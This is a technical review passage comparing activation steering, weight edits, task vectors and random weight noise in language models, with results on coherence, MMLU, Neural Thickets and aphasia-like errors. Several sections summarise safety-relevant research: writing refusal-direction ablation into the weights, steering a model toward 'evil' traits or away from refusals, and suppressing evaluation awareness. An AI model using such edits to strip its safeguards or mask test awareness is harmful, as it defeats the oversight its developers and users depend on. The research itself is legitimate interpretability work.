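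More training examples may widen the usable range of coefficients. For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors from small datasets worked best at low coefficients, while vectors from larger ones could be used at higher coefficients before quality collapsed. They attribute this to larger datasets producing less noisy vectors. This is plausible because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a vector from few examples is partly a random vector. But they also report that the difference between positive and negative activations got smaller as the dataset grew. The same coefficient would then have produced a smaller change in the activations, which could explain part of the result.

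### Random vectors and a judge's taste for names

Chalnev and colleagues also measured how random vectors affect coherence. They had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini rate each 32-token text from 1 to 10 for how coherent and grammatical it was, then rescaled the ratings to a 0-to-1 scale. As the random vectors grew larger, coherence stayed flat at first, then declined gradually.

A different vector, taken from Chalnev and colleagues' steering method, raised coherence. The method learns to predict how adding any vector will change the SAE features active in the model's text. The prediction includes a constant term, the same for every vector, and the method subtracts a direction computed from this term. When they steered with this direction alone, coherence rose from about 0.64 without steering to 0.72 at scale 60, then fell quickly at higher scales.

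They offer two explanations. The first is that steering in general may activate features associated with incoherent text, and the vector may counteract them. The second is that the judge may have rated texts with names more highly, in which case the rise would not be evidence of greater coherence. The vector made the model use more proper nouns, and at scale 100 nearly every text contained one. Replacing the names with common nouns and having the judge score the texts again would test this second explanation.

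Unlike a random vector, a vector for London adds names to the text. If the judge gives higher scores to text with names, the London vector will seem to do less damage than noise even when both harm the text equally. AxBench uses the same judge, so its fluency scores could have the same bias.

### Steering against prompting on 50 behaviours

Bas and Novak's November 2025 study found the starkest loss of coherence. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards personality traits, misaligned behaviours, personas, writing styles and public figures, and used GPT-4.1 to score the answers from 0 to 100. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models.

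These averages probably exaggerate how much careful steering reduces coherence. Bas and Novak describe them as covering all trials, and their search included coefficients up to 20, where coherence approached zero. If those trials are in the average, 49.3 reflects the range of coefficients they tried more than the coherence at the best setting. Prompting has no coefficient, so its average includes no such trials. Bas and Novak also tested only one layer of one model.

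Steering expressed personality traits slightly more strongly than prompting the same model (90.8 against 87.9), but public figures much less strongly (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can shift a general disposition but can't supply the facts needed to speak as Marie Curie. Naming her in a prompt lets the model use what it learned about her in training, while the vector may add only what the examples used to build it had in common.

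### Steering only the tokens that need it

Herbster and colleagues show that steered text can stay coherent when researchers choose the steering setting to preserve coherence. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a malicious system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion in three ways. The first added a fixed vector to every token. The other two changed only tokens on the wrong side of a probe's decision boundary. One moved each token to a fixed target, and the other reflected it across the boundary. For example, with the boundary at 2, a full reflection moves a component of −1 to 5 and one of 1.5 to 2.5, but leaves one of 3 unchanged.

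They required steering to keep at least 90% of the coherence the model had under a benign prompt, then picked the layer and coefficient that gave the most honesty or compassion within that limit. The table also lists MMLU accuracy, which was 82.2% without steering.

| Steering on Llama-3.3-70B | Trait score | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, none | 24 | 94 | 82.2% |
| Honesty, fixed vector | 75 | 89 | about 69% |
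| Honesty, fixed target | 77 | 87 | 65.8% |
| Honesty, reflection | 62 | 89 | 78.9% |
| Compassion, none | 25 | 88 | 82.2% |
| Compassion, fixed vector | 78 | 87 | about 75% |
| Compassion, fixed target | 75 | 91 | 78.3% |
| Compassion, reflection | 71 | 95 | 82.1% |

Coherence never fell by more than 7 points, but MMLU accuracy fell by 13 to 16 points in two of the honesty settings, a loss that coherence scores alone would not have shown. Moving tokens to a fixed target hurt MMLU because ordinary exam text often fell on the dishonest side of the boundary, so the method steered tokens that needed no correction. Reflection, by contrast, moves a token near the boundary only slightly.

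Herbster and colleagues also tested longer conversations, in which the steered model talked to an unsteered copy of itself for 5 turns in 20 honesty scenarios and for 10 turns in 40 compassion scenarios. All three methods kept the model honest and coherent over 5 turns. In the compassion conversations, coherence declined under the fixed vector, and the share of repeated four-token sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn. Reflection stayed stable. The fixed vector's coherence was 87 in a single-turn test at the same setting, so that test did not reveal the decline.

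The researchers checked the judge in three ways, some more independent than others. Pairwise comparisons ranked the coefficients in nearly the same order, but the same judge made them. The researchers measured cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, only on the first 50 tokens, so it couldn't detect later repetition. The best check compared sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) of the steered answers with those of answers the model gave under a benign prompt. Similarity peaked at about the same layers that the judge had rated highest. Results on Qwen3.6-27B were broadly similar, with coherence of 92 to 95 at the chosen settings when the researchers steered every token.

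### Does the usable range narrow in larger models?

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 post, argues that steering works less well in larger models. The author had Anthropic's Claude make a vector by subtracting the activations for "hawk" from those for "owl" in a single sentence, then add it while Gemma 3 models of different sizes answered what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon). The usable range lay between the strength at which a model began to answer "owl" and the strength at which it failed simple coding problems. Smaller models had such a range, but the largest became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Two more questions, on geography and planets, showed the same trend in the three smaller models.

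If the trend is general, it would undermine attempts to suppress evaluation awareness in the most capable models. But the evidence is thin, consisting of three questions with one word pair each and five coding problems, so each problem accounts for 20 percentage points. Readers objected that the method was the simplest available and suggested steering at more layers. One reader reported no clear limit for a different steering method on Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters.

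The author suspects that making a model state a specific false fact is unusually difficult, perhaps because larger models store facts more redundantly. The difference between model sizes worries the author more, but redundancy could explain that too, even if the usable range of steering strengths doesn't generally narrow as models grow. Larger models might still be easy to steer towards a trait, as Herbster and colleagues' results at 27 and 70 billion parameters suggest. Their study included no small models, so it doesn't show whether the range is narrower in larger ones. A better test would build the same trait vectors from many examples at several model sizes and measure each push relative to the norm of the activations.

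### Three ways to match noise to steering

A comparison between a concept vector and a random one has to hold something equal, and the result depends on what. Suppose a researcher tries to stop a model from refusing requests and gets these invented results:

| Norm | Concept vector: answers without refusing | Coherence | Random vector: answers without refusing | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 90 | 5% | 90 |
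| 20 | 40% | 85 | 6% | 90 |
| 40 | 80% | 70 | 10% | 88 |
| 80 | 95% | 20 | 40% | 70 |

When both vectors have a norm of 40, the model answers 80% of the requests with the concept vector and 10% with the random vector, so direction matters at that norm. But the concept vector also damages the model more, lowering coherence to 70, compared with 88 for the random vector. Some of the difference in refusals could come from that damage.

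At an equal coherence of 70, the concept vector has norm 40 and the random vector has norm 80. The rates are now 80% and 40%, so random noise that reduces coherence equally reaches half the concept vector's rate. *Steer Like the LLM* makes the same kind of comparison by searching for the coefficient that gives each steering method a target coherence. Similarly, when Chalnev and colleagues collected training data for their method, they scaled every vector until it raised the model's prediction loss by 0.5.

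Matching vectors by coherence is affected by any bias in the judge. If the judge scores text with names as more coherent, a vector that adds names needs a larger norm to reach the target. Matching also fails where coherence stays flat as the norm grows. The random vector has a coherence of 90 at both norm 0 and norm 20, so a target of 90 doesn't determine its norm.

The researcher can match the vectors by behavioural effect, scaling both until the model answers 40% of requests. This takes a norm of 20 for the concept vector, which leaves coherence at 85, and a norm of 80 for the random vector, which leaves it at 70. The comparison now measures how much coherence is lost for a given change in behaviour. This works for refusals because noise can weaken them, but no amount of noise is likely to make a model talk about weddings in 40% of its answers. The behavioural measure must also exclude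 gibberish, which could otherwise count as an answer because it contains no refusal.

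## How a change in weights changes activations

Steering changes an activation directly, whereas fine-tuning and weight noise change the matrices that produce it. Take a single linear layer, which turns an input x into Wx + b. Here W is a weight matrix and b is the bias, a list of numbers that the layer adds whatever the input. If a researcher replaces W with W + D and b with b + c, the output becomes

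(W + D)x + (b + c) = (Wx + b) + Dx + c

so it shifts by Dx + c. This is exact, however large D is. Approximation comes in when someone replaces Dx, which depends on the input, with a vector that doesn't, or when several layers change at once.

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this equation to describe fine-tuning and steering as versions of one intervention. The paper also compares how their effects change with strength on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Changing weights and adding a vector gave curves of similar shape. The preference for the target concept rose roughly in a straight line and then levelled off, while the model's ability to give a valid answer was highest near zero strength and declined on both sides.

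### Biases and rank-one changes

If D is zero, the output changes by c for every input. Adding a bias to a matrix that writes to the residual stream is therefore the same as adding a steering vector at every token. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) states that a constant offset cannot be absorbed into weights. This is true of the matrix W, because D(−x) = −Dx, so no change to W can give x and −x the same nonzero shift. Llama models have no biases in these layers, so a researcher would have to add one.

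The equivalence has three conditions:

- **Position.** A bias acts on every token, including the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues added their vectors only after the user's prompt, and no fixed bias reproduces that.
- **Location.** Bias tuning usually acts before a module's output joins the residual stream and steering acts after, as *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) notes. A bias on the MLP's output still gives the same sum as a vector added at the end of the layer. A bias on the attention output doesn't, because the MLP in that layer reads it too.
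- **Normalisation.** Gemma-style blocks, which *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) analyses, also normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the stream. A bias placed before that step changes size from token to token.

The simplest nonzero D is a rank-one matrix, D = v pᵀ, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is vᵢpⱼ. It gives

Dx = (p · x) v

so the layer adds v in proportion to how well the input matches the pattern p. With p = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the input (2, 3, 6) receives 3.6v and the input (−4, 3, 6) receives nothing. An input that points away from p receives a negative multiple of v, so the same edit steers it backwards.

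LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that takes little compute, trains a sum of a few such terms. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this as conditional steering, in which one of LoRA's two matrices holds the patterns and the other holds the directions. Abdelnabi and Salem's edit for test awareness also depended on the input, because adding a probe direction to a row of a weight matrix makes one output entry rise with the amount of that direction in the input.

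A rank-one change can reproduce any given shift δ for one nonzero input x. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that the smallest such change is

D = δ xᵀ / (x · x)

where the size of a matrix is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Another input of the same length with a cosine of 0.5 to x receives only half of δ. Matching a set of shifts at different tokens therefore generally takes a different rank-one change for each token, as *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) found when it rewrote the effect of a prompt as a change in weights.

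Fine-tuning seems to need this dependence on the input more for teaching some things than others. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), trained steering vectors improved maths scores about as much as full fine-tuning for nearly every pair of model and dataset, and LoRA usually closed the remaining gap. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) found similar results in image and video models after reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. On three of four models, a LoRA with as many parameters as the vectors had no detectable advantage over them, and on the fourth it did worse. But when fine-tuning taught a model to draw six fictional people it had never seen, vectors recovered only 68–83% of the gain in likeness, and the LoRA recovered more.

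Adding the same vector for every input may be enough to make a model use an ability it already has, while new content may require different shifts for different inputs. Even when one vector is enough, it still has to be found. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) extracted vectors from trained LoRAs by averaging the shifts they caused. These matched the LoRA at early layers, but their results varied more and generalised worse.

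### Writing an ablation into the weights

To get the effect of directional ablation along a unit vector u from the weights alone, a researcher replaces every matrix that writes to the residual stream with

W′ = W − u uᵀW

The new output is W′z = Wz − (u · Wz) u, which is the old output without its component along u. If Wz = (2, 3, 6) and u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the component is 3.6 and the new output is (−0.16, 0.12, 6).

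*Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) lists the token and position embeddings and the output matrices of the attention and MLP modules as the matrices that need this edit. Output biases need it too, because a bias can add a component along u even when no matrix does. With these edits, the stream starts with no component along u and never gains one. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) proves that this is equivalent to ablating u after every addition to the stream. Every module receives the same input in both cases, so the two models' outputs match for every prompt, apart from rounding.

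The proof assumes that no earlier contribution to the residual stream has a component along u. Editing only one layer's matrices therefore does not reproduce ablation at that layer, because the stream still carries whatever earlier layers wrote along u. Later layers can also write the component back, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction found at layer 40 from all 80 layers of its model.

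Two features of real models can break the equivalence. If a block normalises a module's output and rescales its entries before adding it, the rescaling can turn a vector perpendicular to u into one that isn't. Some models also use a single matrix both to embed tokens and to compute the logits, so editing it to change the embeddings also changes how the logits are computed. Keeping a separate, unedited copy for the logits avoids this.

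### Weight absorption

Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, ask more generally which kinds of steering can be folded into existing weights. Their answer, published in October 2026, is affine steering, which replaces an activation x with Mx + c for a fixed matrix M and vector c. If a linear layer produces x from an input h, then

M(Wh + b) + c = (MW)h + (Mb + c)

and a new matrix MW with a new bias Mb + c gives the steered output at no extra cost. Steering just before a linear layer folds into that layer in the same way.

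Adding a vector, scaling, clamping and ablation are all affine, so they can all be folded into the weights at such a point. A fixed rotation can be too, because it multiplies every activation by the same matrix. Aparin and Gaintseva's rotation isn't affine, because it turns each activation by whatever angle reaches the target cosine. Herbster and colleagues' method isn't affine either, because it steers only tokens on the wrong side of a boundary. The model has to compute both of these while it runs.

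Zhu and Khalili use the result to make steering depend on the input. They train a quadratic probe, which scores a concept as xᵀQx + q · x + k, where Q is a symmetric matrix. The direction in which this score rises fastest is 2Qx + q, so steering with strength α gives

x′ = (I + 2αQ)x + αq

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. This is affine. They prove that no smooth score more complicated than a quadratic has this property, so steering along the gradient of a more flexible probe always costs extra computation.

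Three methods of steering one attention head of Llama-2-7B were tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each method was scored by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. The quadratic probe scored 20.4%, a difference in means 18.8% and a linear probe 13.3%. Replacing the quadratic probe's changing direction with its average lowered its score to 13.5%, so its gain over the linear probe came from adapting to each activation. Its lead over the difference in means is small.

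M cannot be absorbed exactly into the weights in the residual stream, where most steering takes place, because the stream reaches the next layer without passing through any matrix. A bias can still supply c. For a full M in 4,096 dimensions, the model must do an extra multiplication by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix for every token at each steered layer. Zhu and Khalili suggest low-rank or diagonal versions of M to reduce this computation.

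### Task vectors

The methods so far start with a direction in activation space. A task vector starts with training. It is the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning and before:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)

Ilharco and colleagues showed in 2023 that adding a multiple of the task vector τ to the original weights can give the model the trained behaviour, subtracting it can suppress the behaviour, and adding several task vectors can combine behaviours. In a single layer with input x, a weight change of −D shifts the output by exactly −Dx. Across many layers, the effects of adding and subtracting aren't exact opposites, because each layer's shift changes the next layer's input.

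A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including the style and length of the training answers. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) describes a related method, contrastive weight steering, which gets its direction by subtracting the weights of one model from those of another trained on the opposite behaviour. This should cancel changes that both training runs share, much as a difference in means cancels what positive and negative examples have in common.

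Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, make a similar weight change without training. They take a steering vector scaled to norm 1, s, and set D = s pᵀ. To choose p, they split W into rank-one pieces σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ with perpendicular directions (its singular value decomposition) and estimate the layer's average input μ. Then

p = Σ ±σᵢvᵢ

with each sign chosen so that vᵢ contributes positively for μ. This makes D the same size as W, so a single coefficient sets the relative change in every layer. It also guarantees that the average input moves towards s, but a particular input can still move away from it.

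The table shows their results for making Llama-3.1-8B behave in an "evil" way. A judge scored the trait from 0 to 100, and the researchers reported each method at its highest trait score with coherence of at least 70. GSM8K is a test of school maths problems.

| Method | Trait score | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.0 | 68.3% | 77.1% |
| Activation steering | 14.1 | 67.3% | 75.8% |
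| Training-free task vector | 63.3 | 68.3% | 76.4% |
| Ordinary task vector | 95.6 | 65.2% | 60.0% |

Fine-tuning had the strongest effect and reduced maths performance the most. The training-free edit raised the trait far more than steering did, but this doesn't show that weights are generally a better place to intervene. On a Qwen model, the two methods were almost equal for sycophancy, at 89.8 and 90.5. The edit also adds s in proportion to p · x, so it differs from constant steering both in where it is applied and in how its strength varies between tokens.

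### First-order steering

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, go from trained weights back to steering vectors. Their October 2026 method takes a LoRA weight change, multiplies it by a strength *s*, and measures how fast a layer's activation changes as *s* increases from zero. This rate of change, J(x), is a vector that depends on the input x. Averaging it over many prompts gives a fixed steering vector A:

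h(x, *s*) ≈ h(x, 0) + *s* J(x) ≈ h(x, 0) + *s* A

Each ≈ introduces an error. For example, suppose two layers each multiply their input by 1, and fine-tuning changes both multipliers to 1 + 0.5*s*. For an input of 1, the output at *s* = 1 is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, but the first-order estimate is 2. The estimate is 0.25 too low because it leaves out the product of the two changes, 0.5*s* × 0.5*s*. This error shrinks with the square of *s*, so at *s* = 0.1 it is 0.0025.

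Lowering *s* shrinks the averaging error only by the same factor as the true shift. In the same example, the rate of change is 1 for an input of 1 and −1 for an input of −1. The average rate is zero, so the steering vector is also zero, even though the weight change affects both inputs.

Kunda and colleagues trained LoRAs for three styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. They then tested every combination of the styles on three models, using a classifier to check whether each requested style appeared. The table compares the combined weight changes with the vectors derived from such changes.

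| Model | Changed weights | Vectors at all layers | Vectors at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 89.4% | 76.4% | 55.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.7% | 32.6% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 68.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% |

On Qwen, the vectors kept most of the effect. On the other two models, they lost about half of it or more, and analogies almost disappeared. Mistral used analogies in 77.5% of the relevant answers with changed weights, but in 0.3% with vectors at all layers. Elaborate analogies depend on the question, so averaging over prompts may remove most of what the LoRA learned. The scores don't separate the effect of averaging from the error due to large *s*. A researcher could separate them by adding J(x) for each prompt instead of A.

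Even so, the vectors worked better than the alternatives. At a single layer, they averaged 42.6% across the three models, compared with 27.4% for Contrastive Activation Addition and 30.3% for the best of the other existing methods. Kunda and colleagues also trained extra terms in the weight change to keep both errors small, which raised the average to 46.4%, with nearly all of the improvement on Qwen.

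How well an added vector can reproduce a weight change also depends on where it is added. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* works out the first-order effects of small weight changes in an MLP. A shift before the MLP can reproduce changes to the matrices that read its input, but not to the matrix that writes its output, so a shift after the MLP can cover more. A shift at the end of the whole layer also covers changes in attention.

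Steering at the end of a layer can also differ from fine-tuning. Suppose a layer outputs x + F(x), where F sets negative numbers to zero, so inputs of 1 and −1 give 2 and −1. Fine-tuning can double F, which changes the outputs to 3 and −1. Steering at the end of the layer acts only on the sum, and no single multiplier turns 2 into 3 while leaving −1 unchanged. The gap can be small in practice. Trained shifts that depend on the input came within 0.2–0.9% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on average.

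### Gaussian noise in a weight matrix

For weight noise, D is a matrix N whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Entry *i* of the shift is

(Nx)ᵢ = Σⱼ Nᵢⱼxⱼ

Each term has variance σ²xⱼ², and the variances of independent terms add, so each coordinate of the shift has variance σ²‖x‖² and standard deviation σ‖x‖. With *d* output coordinates, the whole shift has norm close to σ‖x‖√*d*.

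For example, an input with *d* = 4,096 dimensions has norm 64 after normalisation to a typical entry size of 1. If σ = 0.005, each coordinate of the activation shifts by about 0.005 × 64 = 0.32, and the whole shift has norm 0.32 × 64 ≈ 20. Like any random vector of that norm, the shift typically has a component of only about 0.32 along a given concept direction.

For a single input x, the shift Nx looks like a random vector of norm 20. With a second input y, the similarity between the shifts Nx and Ny depends on the similarity between the inputs. The covariance of (Nx)ᵢ and (Ny)ᵢ is σ²(x · y), and dividing by the two standard deviations gives their correlation, (x · y)/(‖x‖‖y‖), which is the cosine between the inputs. Over 4,096 coordinates, the cosine between the two shifts will typically be within about 0.02 of that value.

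| Cosine between two inputs | Cosine between shifts: weight noise | One fixed random vector | Fresh noise at each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | about 0 |
| 0.5 | about 0.5 | 1 | about 0 |
| 0 | about 0 | 1 | about 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | about 0 |

Weight noise shifts the activations of similar tokens in similar directions and those of unrelated tokens in unrelated directions. A fixed random vector shifts every token's activations in the same direction, so it isn't a substitute for weight noise, even at the same norm.

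Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, used the variance formula to replace weight noise with activation noise during training. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, they could draw 1,000 random numbers per example instead of a million. Each example's activations have the same distribution either way, but they deliberately removed the correlation between examples. *Flipout* (2018) adds that the replacement is exact only in fully connected networks that don't reuse weights. A transformer applies the same matrices at every token, so drawing activation noise independently for each token loses the relation between tokens shown in the table.

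*Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) argues that noise in weights and noise in biases have similar effects. It adds the same random number to every weight in a row, so the resulting shift in activations depends only on the sum of the input's entries. It then assumes this sum is similar for all inputs. The argument fails if each weight gets independent noise, because the shift then also depends on the input's direction.

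Weight noise acts partly like a random steering vector if the inputs have a large average in common. Each input x is μ + r, where μ is that average and r is what distinguishes the input from others. The noise shifts the output by Nx = Nμ + Nr, where Nμ is a fixed random vector added at every token and Nr varies with the input. If x has norm 64, μ has norm 48, and μ is perpendicular to r, then r has norm about 42. With σ = 0.005, Nμ has norm about 15 and Nr about 14, so the shift would be roughly half a random steering vector and half a disturbance that changes with the input.

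Noise also spreads its effect much more thinly than a targeted change of the same size. The Frobenius norm of N is about σ × 4,096 ≈ 20. A rank-one change of that size shifts an input of norm 64 by about 1,300 if the input lies along its pattern p, 64 times as much as the noise does. If the input's cosine with p is only 1/64, the two shifts are equally large. Weight noise matched to a task vector by Frobenius norm can therefore have a far smaller effect on the activations that matter.

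These figures describe one matrix. When researchers add noise to every matrix, each later layer receives an input that earlier noise has shifted, and the formula gives only the shift that the layer itself adds.

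## Random weight noise and task performance

The effect of adding noise to every weight matrix is hard to calculate, so researchers run the noisy model and measure what it can still do. Strong noise damages the model, but weak noise sometimes raises its score on a test. A researcher who tries thousands of random changes and keeps the best ones can get large gains, which can look like the result of steering.

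### Forms of weight noise

For each weight w, the researcher draws an independent Gaussian number ε with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then changes the weight in one of two ways:

w′ = w + σε (additive)

w′ = w(1 + σε) (proportional)

The table shows what each does to three weights when ε = 1.

| Original weight | Additive, σ = 0.005 | Proportional, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
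| 0.2 | 0.205 | 0.25 |

Additive noise changes all weights by similar amounts, which matters most for small weights. Proportional noise changes large weights most and leaves zero weights unchanged. The two values of σ are therefore not comparable. Additive noise with a σ of 2 would be much larger than any ordinary weight, while proportional noise with a σ of 2 typically changes a weight by about twice its size and flips the sign of about 31% of the weights.

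Additive noise shifts each output coordinate with variance σ²‖x‖², as given in the previous section. With proportional noise, the variance for coordinate *i* is σ² Σⱼ (Wᵢⱼxⱼ)², so the shift tends to be largest in coordinates that are sums of large terms.

Researchers can add noise to the whole model, one layer, a single matrix or a fraction of a layer's units. A random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, determines every ε. Researchers can therefore recreate 50 noisy versions of a model exactly from one copy of the weights, 50 seeds and their values of σ. Each seed gives only one draw of the noise, so a result from a single seed may be due to chance.

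### Damaged models and patients with aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language ability, often after a stroke, and patients with it make characteristic mistakes when they name pictures. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) compared the mistakes of 88 patients on 175 pictures with those of a noisy version of LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-parameter model that takes images and text. They applied proportional noise to one of the model's 40 layers at a time, with σ from 1.1 to 2.0, and changed between 10% and 100% of the layer's units. With 50 seeds per setting, the model made about 37 million naming attempts.

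The damage increased with the strength of the noise. The mildest settings lowered the share of correct names by 5 to 10 percentage points, and the strongest left only 10–25% correct. Noise in an early layer did more harm than noise in a late one, presumably because more layers then processed the disturbed activations. On average across all settings, the model named about 25% of the pictures correctly with noise in one of the first few layers and about 80% with noise in the last layer.

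Yang and colleagues sorted the responses into eight categories and asked whether the patients and the model gave each kind of response to the same pictures. The table shows the rank correlations across the 175 pictures, with illustrative responses to a picture of a cat.

| Response | Example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "cat" | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word | "table" | 0.44 |
| No response | – | 0.42 |
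| Mixed (similar meaning and sound) | "rat" | 0.41 |
| Nonword that sounds similar | "cag" | 0.35 |
| Semantic (similar meaning) | "dog" | 0.32 |
| Formal (similar sound) | "mat" | 0.11 |
| Neologism (unrelated invented word) | "plimb" | 0.08 |

Without noise, the correlation for correct responses was only 0.13. All but the last two correlations in the table are statistically significant. Yang and colleagues had predicted that formal errors and neologisms would not match, because the model generates pieces of written words and has no stage that assembles speech sounds.

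Similar-sounding nonwords complicate the explanation because they did match, although they too are defined by sound. The researchers attribute this to some pictures being hard for both patients and the model. With noise at layer 19, the correlation for formal errors rose to 0.27. Chance may have inflated this value, since it is the highest from 40 layers, but it equals the highest correlation for correct responses in four smaller models, and the researchers count that result as a match.

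The model's most common error on a picture matched the patients' only where both mostly gave no response. On the 36 pictures where patients most often produced nonwords, the model usually produced nothing. Among 68 patients with at least four sessions, the noise level that best matched them did not fall significantly as their naming improved. The paper says that noise reproduced patients with the most severe aphasia worst, but its correlation of −0.75 implies the opposite, since higher values on the severity scale mean milder aphasia.

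The semantic errors matter most for the comparison with steering because the noise wasn't aimed at any concept, yet some mistakes were related in meaning to the right answer. Noise flattened the model's output probabilities, and semantic errors appeared while this flattening was still mild, probably because words such as "dog" were already likely alternatives to "cat". If a model outputs "dog" instead of "cat" after random damage, that is therefore not evidence that the noise contained a direction for animals.

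### Neural Thickets

In March 2026, Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, reported that random weight noise can also make a model better at a task. They added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.005 to every weight of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They then estimated the solution density, the probability that a noisy model beats the original by at least a margin *m*:

δ(*m*) = P[score(θ + σε) ≥ score(θ) + *m*]

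Here θ stands for all the weights. With *m* = 0, the density on GSM8K rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that combines given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. These densities include noisy models that only equalled the original. If noise changed which questions a model got right but not its overall ability, about half of the noisy models would still match or beat the original. The densities of 60% and 64% may therefore mostly show that large models tolerate noise that severely damages small ones. The density also grew with model size when Gan and Isola required a gain of 5%, which is better evidence of real improvement.

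Gan and Isola found that different noise helped on different tasks. They scored 500 noisy models on seven tasks in maths, programming, story writing and chemistry, ranked the models on each task, and averaged the correlations between the rankings. Their measure of specialisation is 1 minus this average, so it would be 0 if the models ranked in the same order on every task, and about 1 if performance on one task did not predict performance on another. The measure increased with model size, and they conclude that specialists surround the original weights in a dense "thicket". But it would also be near 1 if all 500 models were equally good and their scores varied at random, because the rankings would then be unrelated. Scoring the same models again on fresh questions would separate specialists from lucky ones.

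A small experiment by Gan and Isola suggests that useful variety might come from training on varied data. They trained a simple network to continue curves, then added noise with σ = 0.002. When the network had trained on several kinds of curve, including sine waves and straight lines, noise made it produce many different continuations, some better than the original's. A network trained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect on its linear test, and noise couldn't help. Small noise barely changed the output of an untrained network.

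Their method for exploiting the noise, RandOpt, has four steps:

1. Draw *N* seeds, typically 5,000, and make a noisy model from each.
2. Score every noisy model on a small set of questions with known answers, usually 200.
3. Keep the *K* best models, typically 50.
4. Have all *K* answer each new question, and return the most common answer.

With equal training compute, RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods on models with up to 8 billion parameters. However, RandOpt takes a vote over 50 answers per question, while some of the competing results used one answer. Voting also improved the competing methods, to about 79% on Countdown with a 7-billion-parameter model. RandOpt did much worse with just the best noisy model than with 50.

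Gan and Isola separated RandOpt's gains on GSM8K into those from better formatting and those from better answers. RandOpt raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 86.7%. Of the gains, 19.0 points came from questions the original model had solved but answered in a format that the marking program rejected, and 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong. Those 12.3 points may not all reflect better reasoning, because voting can correct a wrong answer even if none of the noisy models reasons better than the original.

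### The same gains without weight noise

In October 2026, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced the gains and tested how much of the procedure was necessary (*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*). Most of their tests used OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model that scores 66.6% on Countdown. Adding noise to any single component of its first layer, instead of to the whole model, still gave at least 85% of the gain.

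They then left every weight alone. For each member of the ensemble, they drew one random number per token in the vocabulary and added these numbers to the model's logits. A member kept the same numbers for every word of every answer, and always picked the token with the highest total. This changes the token probabilities to

p′(*v*) ∝ p(*v*) exp(σε*ᵥ*)

where ε*ᵥ* is the random number for token *v*. With σ = 2, the value used for this model, a token with ε = 1 becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely relative to a token with ε = 0. One member might slightly prefer to begin with "First" and another with "Let", so they would write different solutions. For any given text, though, the network computes exactly the same activations as before.

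In the simplest comparison, the model answered each question 50 times with ordinary random sampling at a temperature of 0.7, and the most common answer won. This used no fixed biases or selection. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a value below 1 favours likely tokens. The table shows accuracy with 50 votes, with the weight noise chosen from 5,000 candidates and the logit biases from 1,000.

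| Task | Base model | Selected weight noise | Sampling and voting | Selected logit biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 92.1% | 90.7% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 89.4% | 91.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 63.3% | 80.7% | 77.7% | 81.3% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 38.0% | 48.3% | 49.8% | 52.5% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 64.3% | 76.1% | 74.4% | 73.2% |
| ROCStories (everyday stories) | 65.2% | 65.6% | 65.3% | 65.8% |
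| USPTO (chemical reactions) | 28.6% | 42.6% | 36.3% | 42.7% |

On Countdown, all three procedures gained about 25 points. A separate comparison gave weight noise and logit biases the same number of candidates. Their results were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 model-task combinations, and each did better on three of the other six.

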